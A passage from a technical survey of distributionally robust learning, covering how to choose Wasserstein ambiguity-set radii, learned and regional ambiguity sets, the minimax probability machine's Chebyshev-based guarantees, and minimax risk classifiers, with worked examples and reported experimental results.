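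The two normal classes are one-dimensional, so the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. A sample of 5,000 inputs from each class lies about 0.018 from the source on average. But the worst-case error of the threshold at 2 over a ball of that radius is about 7.7%, more than three times the true 2.3%. The bound is valid but loose, because the ball also contains many distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the sample.

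### A weaker requirement

A ball that contains the source gives a valid bound on the source risk for every loss function, but a learner needs that bound only for the models it might choose. With a linear model and the order-1 ball, the worst-case risk is the average loss on the sample plus $\delta\|w\|_*$. It exceeds the source risk when $\delta\|w\|_*$ is larger than the gap between the source risk and the average loss on the sample. That gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, although the constant can depend on $d$. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) extends this kind of guarantee to general losses.

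The same paper credits Blanchet and colleagues with the first rule for the radius that avoids the $n^{-1/d}$ rate. They require only that the ball contain some distribution that has the same best model as the source. For example, when estimating a mean under squared loss, the best estimate for the source is its true mean, so the ball need only contain a distribution with that mean. The smallest shift that produces one moves every training input by the error of the sample mean. For 10,000 examples in the 100-dimensional cube, this requires a radius of about 0.008, compared with 0.45 to contain the source itself.

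This result holds only in the limit of large samples. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) raises this objection and gives finite-sample bounds. The smaller radius also applies only to the learning problem it was derived for. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) still want the set to contain the source, because they consider a user who makes several different decisions from the same data.

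### Why these rules do not address shift

All of these radii allow only for sampling error. If both normal classes move up by 1, the target distribution is about 55 times as far from the source as the sample of 10,000 is. By the triangle inequality, a radius equal to the sampling error plus the size of the shift is enough to contain the target. Someone who knows the size of the shift in advance can use this radius, but the training data provide only the sampling error.

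People mostly choose the radius by cross-validation, training with several radii and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the source, this finds the best radius for the source. In the two-class example, the training data are the same whether the classes later stay where they are, move up by 1 or move down by 1, but the best thresholds are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. No rule that uses only source data can give the right threshold in all three cases.

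Unlabelled target inputs help when only the input distribution changes, which is called covariate shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. This method multiplies each held-out loss by the ratio of the target's input density to the source's. For large samples, it gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss under covariate shift, but not if the relation of label to input also changes.

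Another way to choose the radius is to check the bound on validation data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) divides these data into batches and counts how often a batch's average loss stays below the worst-case risk computed in training. It selects a radius at which at least 90% of batches meet this condition. The paper notes that this is weaker than requiring the ambiguity set to contain the whole distribution, and the check is only as relevant to deployment as the validation data are.

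When data come from several sources, such as hospitals or years, one can simulate a shift by training on all but one source and validating on the one left out. This assumes that the target differs from the sources about as much as the sources differ from each other. Jo and colleagues held out the extremes of each group for the same purpose. They remark that many robust methods choose the radius heuristically or even arbitrarily.

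### A learned centre

The ball can be centred on any estimated distribution, not only the training sample. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the usual guarantee still holds if the ball contains the source with the required probability. Suppose 10,000 inputs come from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions with a known standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A fitted normal distribution then differs from the source only in its mean, by a distance of about $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$. This distance falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of inputs $n$. If the source is not normal, part of the distance remains no matter how much data is collected, and the radius has to cover it. Approximating the fitted distribution with a finite number of points adds a further error that the radius must cover.

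Guo tested learned centres and radii on inventory and portfolio problems. Calibration made the sets more reliable in controlled settings, but it did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions.

### Limits on where the change occurs

A Wasserstein ball limits only the total transport, so the adversary can use all of it where it does the most harm. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the space into regions and limit the transport from each one separately. In the dual, each region has its own multiplier, which penalises moving the training inputs that start there. The set excludes distributions that concentrate all the movement in one region. This is reasonable for sampling error, which tends to spread over the whole space, but a real shift may well be concentrated.

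In the two-class example, an order-1 ball of radius 0.033 let the adversary raise the error to 10% by moving only inputs close to the threshold. We can instead divide the inputs into two regions, those within 1 of the threshold and the rest, and split the same budget in proportion to each region's probability. The worst-case error is then 7.6%.

Papagoudis and Boskos tested the idea on choosing sites for two fire stations in a long, narrow city. They assumed that incidents follow some mixture of three known distributions, and used simulation to size the sets so that they contain the true mixture 70% of the time. This gave a radius of 0.319 for the single ball and budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109 for three regions. In 100 trials with 100 incidents each, the regional budgets led to a lower true cost in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. The regional budgets add up to more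 than the single radius, so the advantage came from the shape of the set, not from a smaller total. The method has no finite-sample guarantee yet, and its calibration depends on knowing the family of distributions.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, restrict the adversary differently. It may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the nominal distribution with anything at all, but only inside a core region that holds most of the source. The worst-case risk is

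$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E[\ell]+\varepsilon\sup_{\text{core}}\ell,$$

where the expectation is over the part of the nominal distribution inside the core. Without the core, the supremum would be infinite for any loss that grows without limit. To find the core, they fit an ellipsoid or box to part of the data and enlarge it until it holds enough of the remaining examples. With 1,000 such examples, it must hold about 99.3% of them to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it holds 95% of the source. A separate term bounds the loss outside the core.

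The set is a poor model of a general shift because it requires most of the distribution to stay exactly as it was. If both normal classes move up by 1, an input 2 below its class mean becomes only 8% as likely as before, so the set would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 92% to contain the shifted distribution. Under the zero-one loss, if the adversary can choose labels too, every threshold with ordinary error $p$ has a worst-case error of $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$, so the best threshold is again the ERM threshold. A surrogate loss can give a different classifier, because the supremum then penalizes confident mistakes.

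Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CivilComments with cross-entropy and simple word features. Adding the contamination term to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 51.6% and mean accuracy from 77.0% to 82.8%. Group DRO without the term reached only 45.3% on the worst group when trained on the same filtered data, so removing unusual comments does not explain the gain. In a regression test, they trained on house prices in eastern California and predicted prices in the west. Their method's average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein ball and $127,000 for ERM.

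### Shapes learned from data

A trained generative model can define the ambiguity set in place of an explicit rule for which distributions are plausible. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data like the training data. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution the network can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a budget $\varepsilon$. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the generator to produce data on which the predictor does badly, with a penalty that grows whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget. The second trains the predictor on the generated data.

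The budget limits the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which allows new inputs at any distance from the training data, so keeping the adversary's inputs realistic is largely up to the generator. The set excludes distributions that the generator cannot produce and those from which typical training data have disappeared. For example, if the training images all show daytime, a generator that makes only night images reconstructs the training images badly and exceeds a small budget. Wen and Yang's analysis assumes that the generator can produce a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every possible target. The worst-case loss found with the generator may then fall below the true worst case by up to $\Gamma$ times the steepest slope of the loss, plus an optimization error.

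They trained a network to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity from Californian data for 2023 and 2024, and tested it on 14 datasets from other years and regions. Their method had the lowest squared error on all 14, with an average of 0.016, compared with 0.029 for a KL ball, 0.034 for a Wasserstein ball and 0.045 for ordinary training. Training took 1,897 seconds instead of 143. They chose the budget, 0.015, for its average performance on validation datasets. However, they list only a training set and the 14 test sets, so they may have chosen it using shifted data that nobody would have before deployment.

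The results also show that Wasserstein distance from the training data is not enough to predict a model's error. The 2021 data from Queensland were at distance 0.31, and a model trained in the ordinary way had an error of 0.070 on them. The 2023 Queensland data were closer, at 0.20, but the error was higher, at 0.095.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between source domains to shape the set. For each domain, the adversary moves inputs to raise the model's loss, subject to two penalties. One grows with the distance moved in the network's internal representation and represents covariate shift. The other is the loss of a second model, trained on a different domain, and represents conditional shift. The adversary therefore looks for inputs near the original data for which the two domains' models predict different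 labels. The set excludes label rules unlike those of any source domain. Duan and colleagues choose the two penalty weights by leaving out one domain at a time.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on predicting which customers would stop buying from an online retailer, using data from before and after its first "buy one, get two free" campaign. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random customer who left above one who stayed. After the campaign, the robust model scored 0.689, ERM 0.659 and group DRO 0.670. An ordinary network had scored 0.729 on customers from before the campaign, so much of the loss remained. The campaign had reversed the relation between large emailed discounts and leaving, and the earlier data probably contained no example of that reversal for the adversary to use. On predicting deaths in intensive care, with one of four US regions held out each time,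 the robust model scored 0.914 and ERM 0.852. Duan and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the clinical shifts being mainly covariate shifts. They caution that if the real shift exceeds the range seen between training domains, performance may degrade much as it does under ERM.

### A centre at the target's inputs

If unlabelled target inputs are available, they can replace the source inputs at the centre of the set. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, let each target input move by at most $\varepsilon_1$ in a network's feature space. For the labels, they fit a separate classifier to each of several sources and let the adversary mix the predicted probabilities. A radius $\varepsilon_2$ limits how far the mixture weights can be from equal. If every source's classifier gives a label a probability of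 at least 0.9 at some input, every mixture does too, so the set excludes any target in which that label has become rare at that input. When there is only one source, they draw ten random subsamples from it and treat each as a source.

The experiments compare two ways of choosing the radii. One uses ten labelled target examples per class, and the other leaves out one source at a time and needs no target labels. The table gives target accuracy in percent. The first three rows are for transfer between sets of digit images, where training used only ten unlabelled target images per class. The comparison column gives the best accuracy among the other methods that did not train on target labels.

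| Source and target | Best other method | Radii chosen without target labels | Radii chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) to MNIST | 66.8 | 85.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST to postal digits (USPS) | 85.4 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| USPS to MNIST | 87.0 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| Waterbirds | 61.4 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| CelebA | 63.0 | 76.0 | 85.0 |
| Coloured digits | 4.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |

Without target labels, scores fall by 0.7 to 9 points, and this gap directly measures how much information about the right radius is missing from the source data. Another reason for caution with the Waterbirds and CelebA results is that all the target examples in each have the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would score 100%. The target in each is the smallest group, waterbirds on land or blond men, and the source contains no examples of it. The digit results do not have this problem.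 On the coloured digits, all the methods fail, probably because colour predicts the label so strongly in the source that every source classifier, and therefore every mixture, relies on it.

Accuracy on the digits was stable over a range of radii when each class had 100 unlabelled target images. With ten per class, accuracy changed sharply once $\varepsilon_1$ reached 0.6, while changing $\varepsilon_2$ made little difference.

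### Coverage against caution

Duan and colleagues compare robustness to an insurance premium, a small loss in normal conditions in return for protection in bad ones. An inventory experiment by Chen and colleagues shows both the loss and the protection, because they controlled how much test demand differed from training demand. A seller orders five products before knowing demand, and pays 3 for each unit left over and 8 for each unit short. Training demand follows a heavy-tailed distribution, and 0%, 10% or 20% of test cases come from a sudden surge in demand. Chen and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ and scored each order by the average of the mean and standard deviation of its cost.

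When the test data contained surges, their set achieved the lowest scores of all the methods. Without surges, a large $\varepsilon$ made the seller too cautious, and some KL and Wasserstein methods did better. With a small $\varepsilon$, their set scored about as well as the best alternatives. Enlarging a KL ball beyond a certain radius changed nothing, because the adversary had already put all the weight on the worst of the available scenarios.

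The seller can therefore get nearly the best result in either situation, but each requires a different $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues state that the true share of contamination cannot be identified from the training data alone, and they treat $\varepsilon$ as a budget for protection. Li and colleagues find the same tension for Wasserstein balls in their simulations. Once the ball contains the target, enlarging it adds no protection but keeps increasing the penalty for robustness.

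## How far apart class means must be when only mean and spread are known

An ambiguity set can be defined by a mean and a spread instead of a ball with a radius. Scarf's inventory problem allowed every demand distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) apply the same idea to classification, assuming only that the mean and covariance matrix of each class are known.

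This set lets the adversary reshape each class in almost any way that keeps its mean and covariance the same. The adversary can concentrate the inputs on a few points, add a long tail, or create inputs unlike any in the training data. It cannot move a class's mean, so the set excludes the version of the two-class example in which both classes move up by 1. The set is useful because it lets us calculate exactly how far apart two classes must be before a linear classifier can have any guarantee.

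### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

Suppose a quantity $X$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and we want the largest possible probability that $X$ is at least $t>0$. For any $c\ge0$, the ratio $(X+c)^2/(t+c)^2$ is at least 1 whenever $X\ge t$, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability we want:

$$P(X\ge t)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2+c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $c=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. For a threshold $k$ standard deviations above the mean, this gives

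$$P(X\ge k\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ and compares it with a threshold $b$. Within a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score has mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, so the bound applies however many features there are. Using only the score does not loosen the bound, because every distribution of scores with this mean and standard deviation comes from some distribution of inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Luo, Qiao and Zhang (2021), in *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures*, restate the general theorem behind this, which is that the most probability a distribution with given mean and covariance can put in a convex region is $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the mean to the region in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance).

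### Choosing the direction

Write $\mu_-,\Sigma_-$ for the lower-scoring class and $\mu_+,\Sigma_+$ for the other. A threshold can lie $k$ standard deviations from both means only if the gap between the mean scores is $k$ times the sum of the two standard deviations. The largest such $k$ for a direction $w$ is the separation ratio,

$$\kappa(w)=\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}}.$$

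(The section on Wasserstein balls used the same letter for the cost of changing a label.) The minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, derive in full, chooses the direction with the largest ratio. Rescaling $w$ does not change the ratio, so one can fix the numerator at 1 and solve

$$\min_w\ \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1.$$

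This is a convex problem, a second-order cone program, and takes about as much computation as a support vector machine. The best $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the minimum. The threshold is

$$b=w\cdot\mu_-+\kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}=w\cdot\mu_+-\kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w},$$

and the worst-case error of each class is $1/(1+\kappa^2)$.

Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori (2012), in *A Unified Robust Classification Model*, describe the problem geometrically. Each class has an ellipsoid centered on its mean and shaped by its covariance, and both ellipsoids grow at the same rate until they touch. They touch at scale $\kappa$, and the decision boundary passes between them at the point of contact. If the convex hulls of the training examples replace the ellipsoids, the same model gives the ordinary hard-margin support vector machine.

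The best direction for separating the classes is not always the line between their means. Suppose the inputs in the two-class example have a second feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes, and a correlation of 0.8 with the first feature within each class. On its own, the second feature doesn't help predict the label. But subtracting 0.8 times the second feature from the first reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap between the means at 4. The ratio of half the gap to the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3.3, and the worst-case error falls from 20% to 8%. If the correlation disappears in deployment, the combined score has a standard deviation of 1.28 and a worst-case error of 29%, compared with 20% without the second feature.

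### What the ratio guarantees

At $\kappa=1$, the gap between the means equals the sum of the standard deviations and the worst-case error is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. At any lower $\kappa$, every linear boundary has a worst-case error above 50% on at least one class. A worst-case error of 10% requires $\kappa=3$, and 1% requires a $\kappa$ of almost 10. Halving a small error requires increasing the gap by about 40%.

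The two normal classes have means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1, so $\kappa$ is 2. The guaranteed upper bound on the error in each class is 20%, nearly nine times the actual error of 2.3%.

No better guarantee is possible from the mean and variance alone, because some distribution reaches the bound. For the lower class, this distribution has 80% of its probability at $-0.5$ and 20% at the threshold, 2. Its mean is $-0.4+0.4=0$ and its variance is $0.8\times0.25+0.2\times4=1$, as required. The upper class mirrors it, with 80% at 4.5 and 20% at 2. (An input on the threshold counts as an error here; moving it slightly past the threshold changes the probability by an arbitrarily small amount.) For a general ratio $\kappa$, the distribution has $1/(1+\kappa^2)$ of its probability on the threshold and the rest $1/\kappa$ standard deviations on the other side of the mean.

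Real features seldom have this distribution. Every input in a class would have to take one of two scores, with the smaller cluster exactly at the boundary. The adversary also chooses the distribution after seeing $w$ and $b$, so it would choose a different one if the boundary moved. A hidden subgroup could produce something closer to this distribution than noise would, for instance if a fifth of a class consists of unusual cases that all resemble the other class.

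### How much extra knowledge is worth

Modest assumptions about the shape of the classes tighten the bound considerably. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (Shen, Wang and van den Hengel, 2010) lists the corresponding conditions for several families of distributions. Solving them for the error gives bounds of $1/(2\kappa^2)$ for symmetric distributions and $2/(9\kappa^2)$ for symmetric distributions with a single peak, as long as these values are below one half. The table compares these bounds with the general bound and with normal classes.

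| Known shape of each class | Error bound at κ = 1 | Error bound at κ = 2 | κ needed for 10% | κ needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Symmetric | 50% | 12.5% | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Symmetric, one peak | 22% | 5.6% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Normal | 16% | 2.3% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Symmetry alone does not lower the bound at $\kappa=1$, because a symmetric class can still have half its inputs one standard deviation below the mean and half one standard deviation above it. Also requiring a single peak rules this out and more than halves the bound.

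Shen and colleagues consider the bound for arbitrary distributions too conservative for many problems. Their application is a detector that scans image windows in stages, where each stage should keep about 99.7% of the faces and may pass half of the background. Without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution, the mean score of the faces would have to lie 18 standard deviations above the threshold to guarantee 99.7%. If the scores are normally distributed, 2.7 standard deviations are enough, and earlier work had found that face detection scores are close to normal.

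The conservatism affects the guarantee more than the classifier. In every row of the table, a higher $\kappa$ means a lower error bound, so the direction with the highest ratio is best in all of them. Lanckriet and colleagues note that for normal classes the boundary is the same and only the guaranteed accuracy changes. A user who ignores the 20% bound and keeps the threshold at 2 therefore still has the same classifier.

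This equivalence no longer holds when the problem includes the error level. If a designer demands an error of at most 10% in each class, the two-class example is infeasible under the general bound, because its ratio is 2 and the bound requires 3. Under the normal assumption, the example is easily feasible. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues object that the worst-case assumption may suit nearly normal data poorly, and develop versions of two related methods for normal classes.

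Lanckriet and colleagues compared the guaranteed accuracy with test accuracy on five datasets, averaging over 50 random splits. All figures are percentages. The kernel columns are for a version with curved boundaries.

| Dataset | Linear, guaranteed | Linear, test | Kernel, guaranteed | Kernel, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2 | 96.0 | 83.6 | 97.2 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 97.3 |
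| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 73.8 | 33.0 | 74.6 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Twonorm consists of two normal classes whose means are four standard deviations apart, as in the running example, and its guarantee of 80.2% is very close to the theoretical 80%. On the diabetes data, the linear guarantee corresponds to a ratio of only 0.67, but the classifier is still right on 74% of the test cases, compared with about 65% for always predicting the more common class. A ratio below 1 rules out a guarantee from means and covariances, but the classes may still be partly separable. Because the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, the experiment measures how loose the bound is when the distribution does not shift.

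### Equal errors and unequal classes

The minimax probability machine gives both classes the same worst-case error, so its guarantee, like that of group DRO, holds for any mix of the classes in deployment. Luo and colleagues object that real classes usually don't have equal error rates. A variant called the minimum error minimax probability machine drops the equal-error requirement and minimizes the average of the two worst-case errors, weighted by how common the classes are.

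Averaging the error guarantees of the two classes can help slightly even when $\kappa$ is below 1. For example, if the classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and their means are 3.7 apart, $\kappa$ is 0.93 and the equal guarantee is a useless 54% error for each class. A threshold halfway between the means guarantees at most 23% error for the narrow class and 72% for the wide one, an average of 47.5%. With equal standard deviations and equally common classes, the average guarantee cannot fall below 50% unless $\kappa$ exceeds 1.

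When one class is rare, the classes must be further apart for the worst-case average error to be useful. If 90% of the examples come from the lower class, always predicting that class has an error of 10%. In the running example, no threshold between the means has a worst-case average error below 14%, so the variant's best rule ignores the input. A linear rule can guarantee an error below 10% only when the ratio exceeds about 2.5. Luo and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that when positive examples are rare enough, the variant's objective depends almost entirely on the negative class. They replace the average error with the $F_\beta$ measure, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

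### When the means and covariances are wrong

The derivation treats the moments as exact, but in practice they are estimated. Lanckriet and colleagues allow for errors in both the means and the covariances with a simple change to the input data. If the true mean of each class may lie up to $\nu$ standard deviations from its estimate in any direction, the ratio in the guarantee falls from $\kappa$ to $\kappa-\nu$. Adding a constant to each estimated variance allows for classes that are more spread out than their samples.

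With 5,000 examples of each class in 100 dimensions, a class mean is typically wrong by about $\sqrt{100/5000}=0.14$ standard deviations. The ratio in the guarantee then falls from 2 to 1.86, and the worst-case error rises from 20% to 22%. Allowing for a real shift raises the worst-case error far more. Covering a movement of one standard deviation in either class requires $\nu=1$, which puts the worst-case error in the running example back at 50%. The ratio would have to be 4 to guarantee an error of at most 10% under that movement.

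Covariance estimates are less reliable. When a dataset has fewer examples than features, there is usually a direction along which all training inputs in the same class have the same score, and different classes have different scores. The estimated standard deviations along that direction are zero, so the ratio is infinite and the formula gives an error bound of zero.

Outliers can also distort the estimates even when they lie on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose 1% of the lower class is wrongly recorded at $-20$. Any threshold near 2 still classifies these inputs correctly, but they increase the estimated standard deviation of the class from 1 to 2.2. This moves the machine's threshold from 2 to 2.7 and raises the error on the upper class to almost 10%. The same points would not affect a support vector machine, because its loss is zero for inputs far enough on the correct side.

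### Curved boundaries and deep networks

A linear boundary fits many problems poorly. The usual remedy is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. With a kernel, the method finds a linear boundary in a space with many more features, which corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. In Lanckriet and colleagues' experiments, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to 90% on the ionosphere data and from 62% to 87% on the sonar data. These guarantees still treat the estimated moments as exact, even though the features in the new space can outnumber the examples. All ten guarantees in the table lie below the test accuracy, but Lanckriet and colleagues left the effect of using estimated moments for later work.

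*Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applies the method in the last layer of a neural network. Instead of cross-entropy, training minimizes the sum of the output's standard deviations in the two classes, with the gap between the class means held at 1. On ten tasks of telling one CIFAR-10 class from the rest, the network's accuracy averaged 0.31 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. He, Guo and colleagues report that its accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's as adversarial changes to the images grew larger. But on the first CIFAR-10 task, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero when each was tested on adversarial images made for it.

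The Chebyshev bound isn't designed for attacks that change every image slightly. Such changes can move the mean of the network's features far enough to take the data outside the ambiguity set. The guarantee is also optimistic for learned features, because training favors features with a large gap between class means and a small spread on the training examples.

### Minimax risk classifiers

When only the mean and spread of each class are known, a rule that randomises can have a lower worst-case error than any fixed boundary. In the two-class example, suppose a rule always gives the lower label below 0.96 and the upper label above 3.04, and chooses at random in between, with even odds at 2. If its probabilities vary suitably between these points, its worst-case error is 10% in each class, half that of the threshold at 2. At every input, the chance of a mistake is at most half the ratio used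 in the Chebyshev argument. That ratio averages 20%, so the average error is at most 10%.

No rule can guarantee a lower average error for two equally common classes, because the two worst-case distributions both put 20% of their probability at 2, where nothing distinguishes the classes. At $\kappa=1$, a random rule of this kind guarantees 25% when the standard deviations are equal, so the coin-toss limit applies only to fixed boundaries. The random rule has a higher error in ordinary conditions, about 4.5% on the actual normal classes, compared with 2.3% for the threshold.

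Minimax risk classifiers, which Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced, extend this idea to many features and any number of classes. They minimize the worst-case zero-one loss over all possible rules, including random ones, without a surrogate loss. A feature map $\Phi(x,y)$ turns an input and its label into a list of numbers, and the ambiguity set limits only the averages of these numbers:

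$$\mathcal B=\big\{\,Q:\ |\mathbb E_Q[\Phi_i(x,y)]-\tau_i|\le\lambda_i\ \text{ for every } i\,\big\}.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the average of feature $i$ in the training data and $\lambda_i$ is a tolerance. If each class has its own features for its frequency and for the values of $x$ and $x^2$, the set fixes the class's mean and variance as before. Other features can record, for example, how often an input of a given class exceeds some value.

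To find the classifier, attach a price $\theta_i$ to each average. For a rule that gives label $y$ at input $x$ with probability $h(y|x)$, the worst-case error is then at most

$$1-\tau\cdot\theta+\sup_{x,y}\big[\Phi(x,y)\cdot\theta-h(y|x)\big]+\sum_i\lambda_i|\theta_i|.$$

To make the supremum at most $s$, the rule must give each label a probability of at least $\Phi(x,y)\cdot\theta-s$. The probabilities at one input sum to 1, so this is possible only if these minimum values sum to at most 1 over every set $C$ of labels. The smallest possible $s$ follows, and training solves

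$$\min_\theta\ 1-\tau\cdot\theta+\max_{x,\,C}\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x,y)\cdot\theta-1}{|C|}+\sum_i\lambda_i|\theta_i|.$$

This is a convex problem, and under mild conditions its minimum equals the lowest worst-case error over the set. The last term works like the penalty in the lasso. A feature whose average is poorly known has a large $\lambda_i$ and therefore little or no influence on the classifier. The classifier gives each label a probability proportional to the amount by which $\Phi(x,y)\cdot\theta$ exceeds $s$. Users who don't want random decisions can choose the most probable label instead, but the error may be up to twice as high. In the two-class example, it doubles from 10% to 20%.

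The maximum over sets of labels makes the problem large, because ten classes have 1,023 non-empty sets for each training input. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) avoid checking every set by sorting the labels by score and adding them one at a time until the value stops rising. They also keep only the constraints and features that matter. Together, these methods make training up to 10 times faster on large datasets and around 100 times faster with many classes.

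More recent work keeps the approach but changes the features or the loss. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* uses simple base classifiers to define the set, and *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) applies minimax risk classifiers to tasks that change over time. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) covers a family of losses between absolute error and cross-entropy. For absolute error, which for label probabilities amounts to the zero-one loss, the worst-case distribution makes all labels equally likely wherever the classifier gives them a probability above zero. The adversary in the two-class example also makes both labels equally likely at 2.

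### When the returned bound is valid

The minimum that training finds is also an upper bound on the classifier's error, provided that the true distribution lies in the set. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, show how large the tolerances must be for this. If no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, there are $m$ features of the input and $K$ classes, and the bound should hold with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

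$$\lambda_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2mK/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 features, two classes, 10,000 examples and a probability of 95%, the tolerance is 0.048. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the input dimension $d$, because only the chosen averages have to be accurate. The radius of a Wasserstein ball that contains the source shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. With few or uninformative features, though, the ambiguity set built from these averages also contains many distributions that are hard to classify, so the bound is valid but high.

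Several earlier methods that use the zero-one loss required the inputs in the ambiguity set to be exactly the training inputs. Such a set never contains the source distribution when inputs vary continuously. Mazuelas and colleagues show that these methods are equivalent to ERM with a particular surrogate loss, so their worst-case error over the set does not bound the error on new examples.

If the true averages lie outside the tolerances, the bound weakens gradually. For any distribution $Q$,

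$$\text{error on }Q\ \le\ \overline R+\sum_i\big(|\mathbb E_Q[\Phi_i]-\tau_i|-\lambda_i\big)|\theta_i|,$$

where $\overline R$ is the bound from training. Mazuelas and colleagues state this for the source, but the argument does not depend on where $Q$ comes from, so it also holds for a target distribution. Someone who knows how far the feature averages have moved can compute a new bound without retraining. If only unlabelled target inputs are available, the averages within each class remain unknown.

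In their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues set the tolerances to only 0.3 standard errors, because tolerances large enough for a guarantee tend to make the classifier too cautious. A normally distributed average falls within 0.3 standard errors of its true value only 24% of the time, so with 1,000 features the source is almost certainly outside the set. The returned number therefore estimates the error but does not guarantee a bound on it. The estimate was fairly good, differing from the test error by around 5 percentage points for the random rule and around 10 for the version that always picks the most probable label. Mazuelas and colleagues recommend training with small tolerances and computing a separate bound with larger ones when a guarantee is needed.

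On ten small datasets, the version without random decisions had a test error within one percentage point of that of a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation. On eight of the ten, its error was lower than that of logistic regression trained over a Wasserstein ball, although the ball had the same fixed radius for every dataset.

Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions*, tested the returned bound with tolerances of one standard error on 13 datasets with 2,000 to 100,000 features and mostly fewer than 200 examples. The cross-validated error was higher than the bound on four of the datasets. The difference was small on most of those four, but on 50 brain tumour samples in four classes, the bound was 18% and the error 38%. Cross-validation is unreliable with so few samples, and the standard deviation of this error estimate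 was 20 points.

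## When the ambiguity sets of two classes overlap

Fixing each class's mean and covariance stops the adversary from moving one class onto the other. A Wasserstein ball around each class does not fix these moments. Let $Q_-$ and $Q_+$ be the nominal input distributions of two equally common classes. The adversary replaces them with any $P_-$ within Wasserstein distance $\theta_-$ of $Q_-$ and any $P_+$ within distance $\theta_+$ of $Q_+$. A class that varies more can have a larger radius, and the adversary cannot move one class further by moving the other less. If the radii are large enough, the two balls share a distribution. The adversary can then give both classes that distribution, so no classifier does better than chance in the worst case.

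### Radii that add up to the distance between the centres

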